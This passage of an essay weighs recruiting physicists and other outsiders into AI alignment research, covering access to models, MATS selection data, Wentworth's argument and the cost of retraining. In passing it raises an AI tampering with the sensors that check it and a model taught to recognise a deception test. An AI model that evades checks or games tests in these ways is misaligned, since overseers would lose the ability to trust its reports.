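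Access to the most capable models is uneven. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the academic David Krueger says many researchers believe they must work in industry to study the latest systems. That belief is partly wrong, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do, and outsiders can study models that anyone can download. But to learn how a company's newest model developed an unwanted behavior, a researcher may need its training records, much as Blackett's scientists needed combat reports that were available only near an operations room.

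The companies that train these models can also use alignment results when they train the next model. More than 40% of Anthropic's first cohort of fellows joined the company full-time, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, so some newcomers end up close to people who can act on their work. But a company racing its competitors may prefer results that don't slow it down. Banks had a similar reason to keep using the Gaussian copula after their own quants had criticised it.

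### How the field treats outsiders

Alignment researchers ask for outside help far more readily than economists asked physicists for it, but they don't always recognise it when it's offered. In the 2026 interviews, five people involved in hiring described questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from elsewhere. Someone with more than 20 years in public health reported hearing that former government employees were too rigid, although public health workers often must act on poor information in emergencies.

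MATS applies some of this caution when it scores applicants. For its experimental projects in summer 2026, it multiplied each applicant's research skill score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if adjacent and by 0.6 if distant. On a hypothetical five-point scale, a researcher from a distant field who scored 4 would count as 2.4, behind a specialist who scored 3. *Are the composite weights right?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, found that other multipliers would hardly have improved predictions of which applicants the mentors wanted. That doesn't show the discount is fair, because the mentors may also undervalue distant experience.

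Publishing habits also make the field harder to enter. Transformer reports that many AI safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time on papers. A biologist who wants to enter the field then has to find blog posts and unpublished drafts, and gets little credit from their own university for contributing to them. Insiders, in turn, complain that people with a background in machine learning assume nobody has studied alignment before and repeat ideas from ten years earlier. Econophysicists likewise overlooked existing work in economics.

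### Wentworth's case for recruiting physicists

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that the field was recruiting the wrong people. His essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, makes the case roughly as follows:

1. Most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy, not on those that might decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth calls this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He links to arguments for this claim but mostly takes it as given.
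2. Funding favours easy problems. A newcomer who tries a hard problem may correctly conclude after a few months that they are getting nowhere, and leave. One who tries an easier problem has something to show and gets another grant.
3. Newcomers also turn away from hard problems by themselves. Someone may want to learn what an AI system knows even when it could have tampered with the sensors people use to check it. They see no way to begin, so they assume the sensors are reliable and work on that version.
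4. People with enough technical knowledge do see ways to begin. Wentworth's main example is the physicists he met around ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.
5. The field has recruited largely through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Wentworth thinks typical members lack the necessary knowledge, which he puts at about the level of a physics postdoc and says takes years to acquire.
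6. The field should therefore recruit physicists, who should form a mostly separate community so that the existing one doesn't draw them towards easy problems.

Wentworth later explained that he valued physicists mainly for how much applied mathematics they know, because people usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles a familiar one. Hopfield's comparison of memory with magnetism is an example, although Fischer Black's failure to recognise the heat equation shows that knowing the mathematics isn't always enough.

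The fourth step is also weaker than it looks, because people who attend a conference on alignment theory have usually found some part of the subject they can work on. We can't infer from them how physicists who have never thought about alignment would fare, or how many others have tried and given up.

### Whether physicists would come, and whether they would help

A French organiser of AI safety courses replied that recruiting for talent had already failed. He had held a symposium for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure, an elite university in Paris. The people who stayed in the field were those who already cared about the subject and were willing to share their work, rather than the most brilliant students. He also pointed to Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who spent two years at OpenAI and, in the organiser's opinion,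 mostly applied techniques he already knew. He predicted that few physicists would be interested and that those few would not do good work.

This is weak evidence against Wentworth. Aaronson is one person, as the organiser acknowledged, and the students were years from being postdocs. Someone from the same French groups pointed out that the groups had never tried to recruit doctoral students. The point about motivation is more convincing. As with Delbrück, a side project is a better sign than a prize that someone will change fields.

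Another critic thought Wentworth had picked the wrong quality, and that the hardest problems need people who can stay confused for years without publishing, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity. But people remember the obsessives who succeeded. A funder can't easily tell whether someone with no results after four years is close to a discovery or completely lost.

Others think engineering and machine learning matter more than physics, because most alignment researchers now train, test or take apart real models. A defender of MATS said in the debate that its mentors increasingly look for people who can carry out research, usually in machine learning.

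The programme's own data seem at first to favour Wentworth. *Are the composite weights right?* examined 480 applicants who reached the last stage. Mentors ranked 65 of them as people they might take. When the paper calculated which scores best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant, research skill received 57% of the weight, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15%, soft skills 5% and machine-learning engineering none. *MATS fellow selection* found that, in three cohorts, a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards.

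But applicants had reached the last stage partly on their machine-learning scores. Someone with a low score had to be unusually good at something else to get that far, which can make a useful skill look worthless among those who remain. The score for research skill also rewarded experience close to the mentors' topics, so it probably reflected a good deal of machine-learning knowledge. The data suggest that MATS could put less weight on coding tests, but they don't show that a physicist who has never trained a model would do well. Application scores of all kinds predicted mentors' ratings poorly, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort.

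Later reviewers of Wentworth's essay also disagreed with each other. One said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found his account of recruitment insightful but thought researchers could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

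Wentworth is probably right that short grants push newcomers towards quick results, and it is reasonable to recruit some physicists for problems that need their mathematics. But a separate community of physicists is a bad idea. The phage group could rely on quick experiments to expose its mistakes. Econophysicists were isolated from economists, and their mistakes persisted. Theories about AI systems that nobody has built yet are at least as hard to check as theories in econophysics, so physicists who work on them need critics from outside their own circle.

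A 2026 course in London may soon provide a better test of this question. Iliad's *Announcing* says the course selects people for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and that some of them will then do a three-month fellowship. If physicists from the course are still working on hard problems in 2029, and people who have never met them use their results, Wentworth's case will look much stronger.

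### Automated research and the value of retraining

Earlier migrations took a decade or more to build a field, and the discovery of DNA's structure came sixteen years after Delbrück reached Caltech. In its September 2026 post "Research acceleration", OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A physicist who began a two-year alignment postdoc in October 2026 would have seven months of it left at that date.

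That date is a target rather than a forecast, and an AI company has commercial reasons to sound ambitious. Still, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had already mitigated alignment failures.

If such systems keep improving, long retraining becomes a worse investment. Suppose there is a fixed chance *q* each year that automation makes a newcomer's research unnecessary. A person who has to train for *n* years can then expect to do only (1 − *q*)ⁿ as much useful work as someone equally able who could start today:

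| Yearly chance of automation | After 10 weeks' training | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 25% | 95% | 75% | 42% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |

At a discount rate of 25% a year, someone who trains for three years has to become more than twice as productive as someone who trains for ten weeks to make up for the delay, but at 5% the delay hardly matters. People who disagree about retraining may therefore agree about its benefits and disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

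The calculation assumes that automation replaces the newcomer, but it could also make their judgement more valuable. Suppose automated researchers produce 500 results in a month, 50 of them wrong, and human reviewers catch four out of five of the wrong results they check. If they check everything, ten wrong results get through. If they have time to check only 100 results chosen at random, 42 get through. Faster automated research makes this worse unless the number of good reviewers grows or the checking can be automated too. If it is automated, someone has to decide whether to trust the automated checker.

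Some of those errors will be hard to see. An automated researcher that tries to lower a model's score on a test for deception might make the model more honest, or it might teach the model to recognise the test. Either would look like progress to someone who saw only the score. In Beth Barnes's debates, honest debaters lost to opponents who used tangled arguments, which suggests that even an intelligent reviewer can fail when an argument is too long to follow.

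clem_acs, who led a PIBBSS fellowship, argues that fundamental research that improves our understanding of agency, minds and learning would be valuable whether or not AI progress suddenly accelerates, and could inform work on current systems.

The need for reviewers supports some kinds of retraining more than others. A mathematician can already check a proof, and may need only a few months to learn which theorems would matter for a real AI system. A graduate student who spends three years learning to run standard experiments is preparing for work that automated researchers will probably take over first. The case for long retraining therefore depends on automation being slow, but recruiting people who already have good judgement in a relevant subject remains fairly well justified even if automation is fast.

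### The conditions side by side

"Partly present" in this table covers both conditions that hold for only some newcomers and conditions for which the evidence is incomplete.

| Condition | In alignment, October 2026 | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers ready to leave their fields | **Partly present.** Many applicants, but an unknown number of established scientists | Physicists facing a shortage of posts in the early 1990s |
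| Posts and pay | **Partly present.** Good stipends, few lasting jobs for people who need supervision | Computational neuroscience when Sloan's fellowships began |
| A tractable first problem | **Partly present.** Easy to find, but researchers dispute which problems matter | Hopfield's network, which was easy for physicists to study but left out much of the brain |
| A common language | **Partly present.** Shared by experimenters, much less by theorists | Cognitive science at the time of the Sloan report |
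| Entry courses | **Present.** Many programmes, with far more applicants than places | The phage course, and Neuromatch for scale |
| Access to the systems studied | **Partly present.** Good for released models, uneven for the newest ones | Wartime operational research, where secrecy kept records from outside laboratories |
| Users who act on results | **Partly present.** AI companies can apply results but also compete with one another | Banks that employed quants |
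| A welcoming host field | **Partly present.** Specialists ask for outsiders but often judge them by insiders' standards | Bioinformatics in biology departments |
| Enough time | **Absent** for retraining that takes years, if OpenAI meets its target; present for short courses | Wartime operational research, which put scientists to work without a course |
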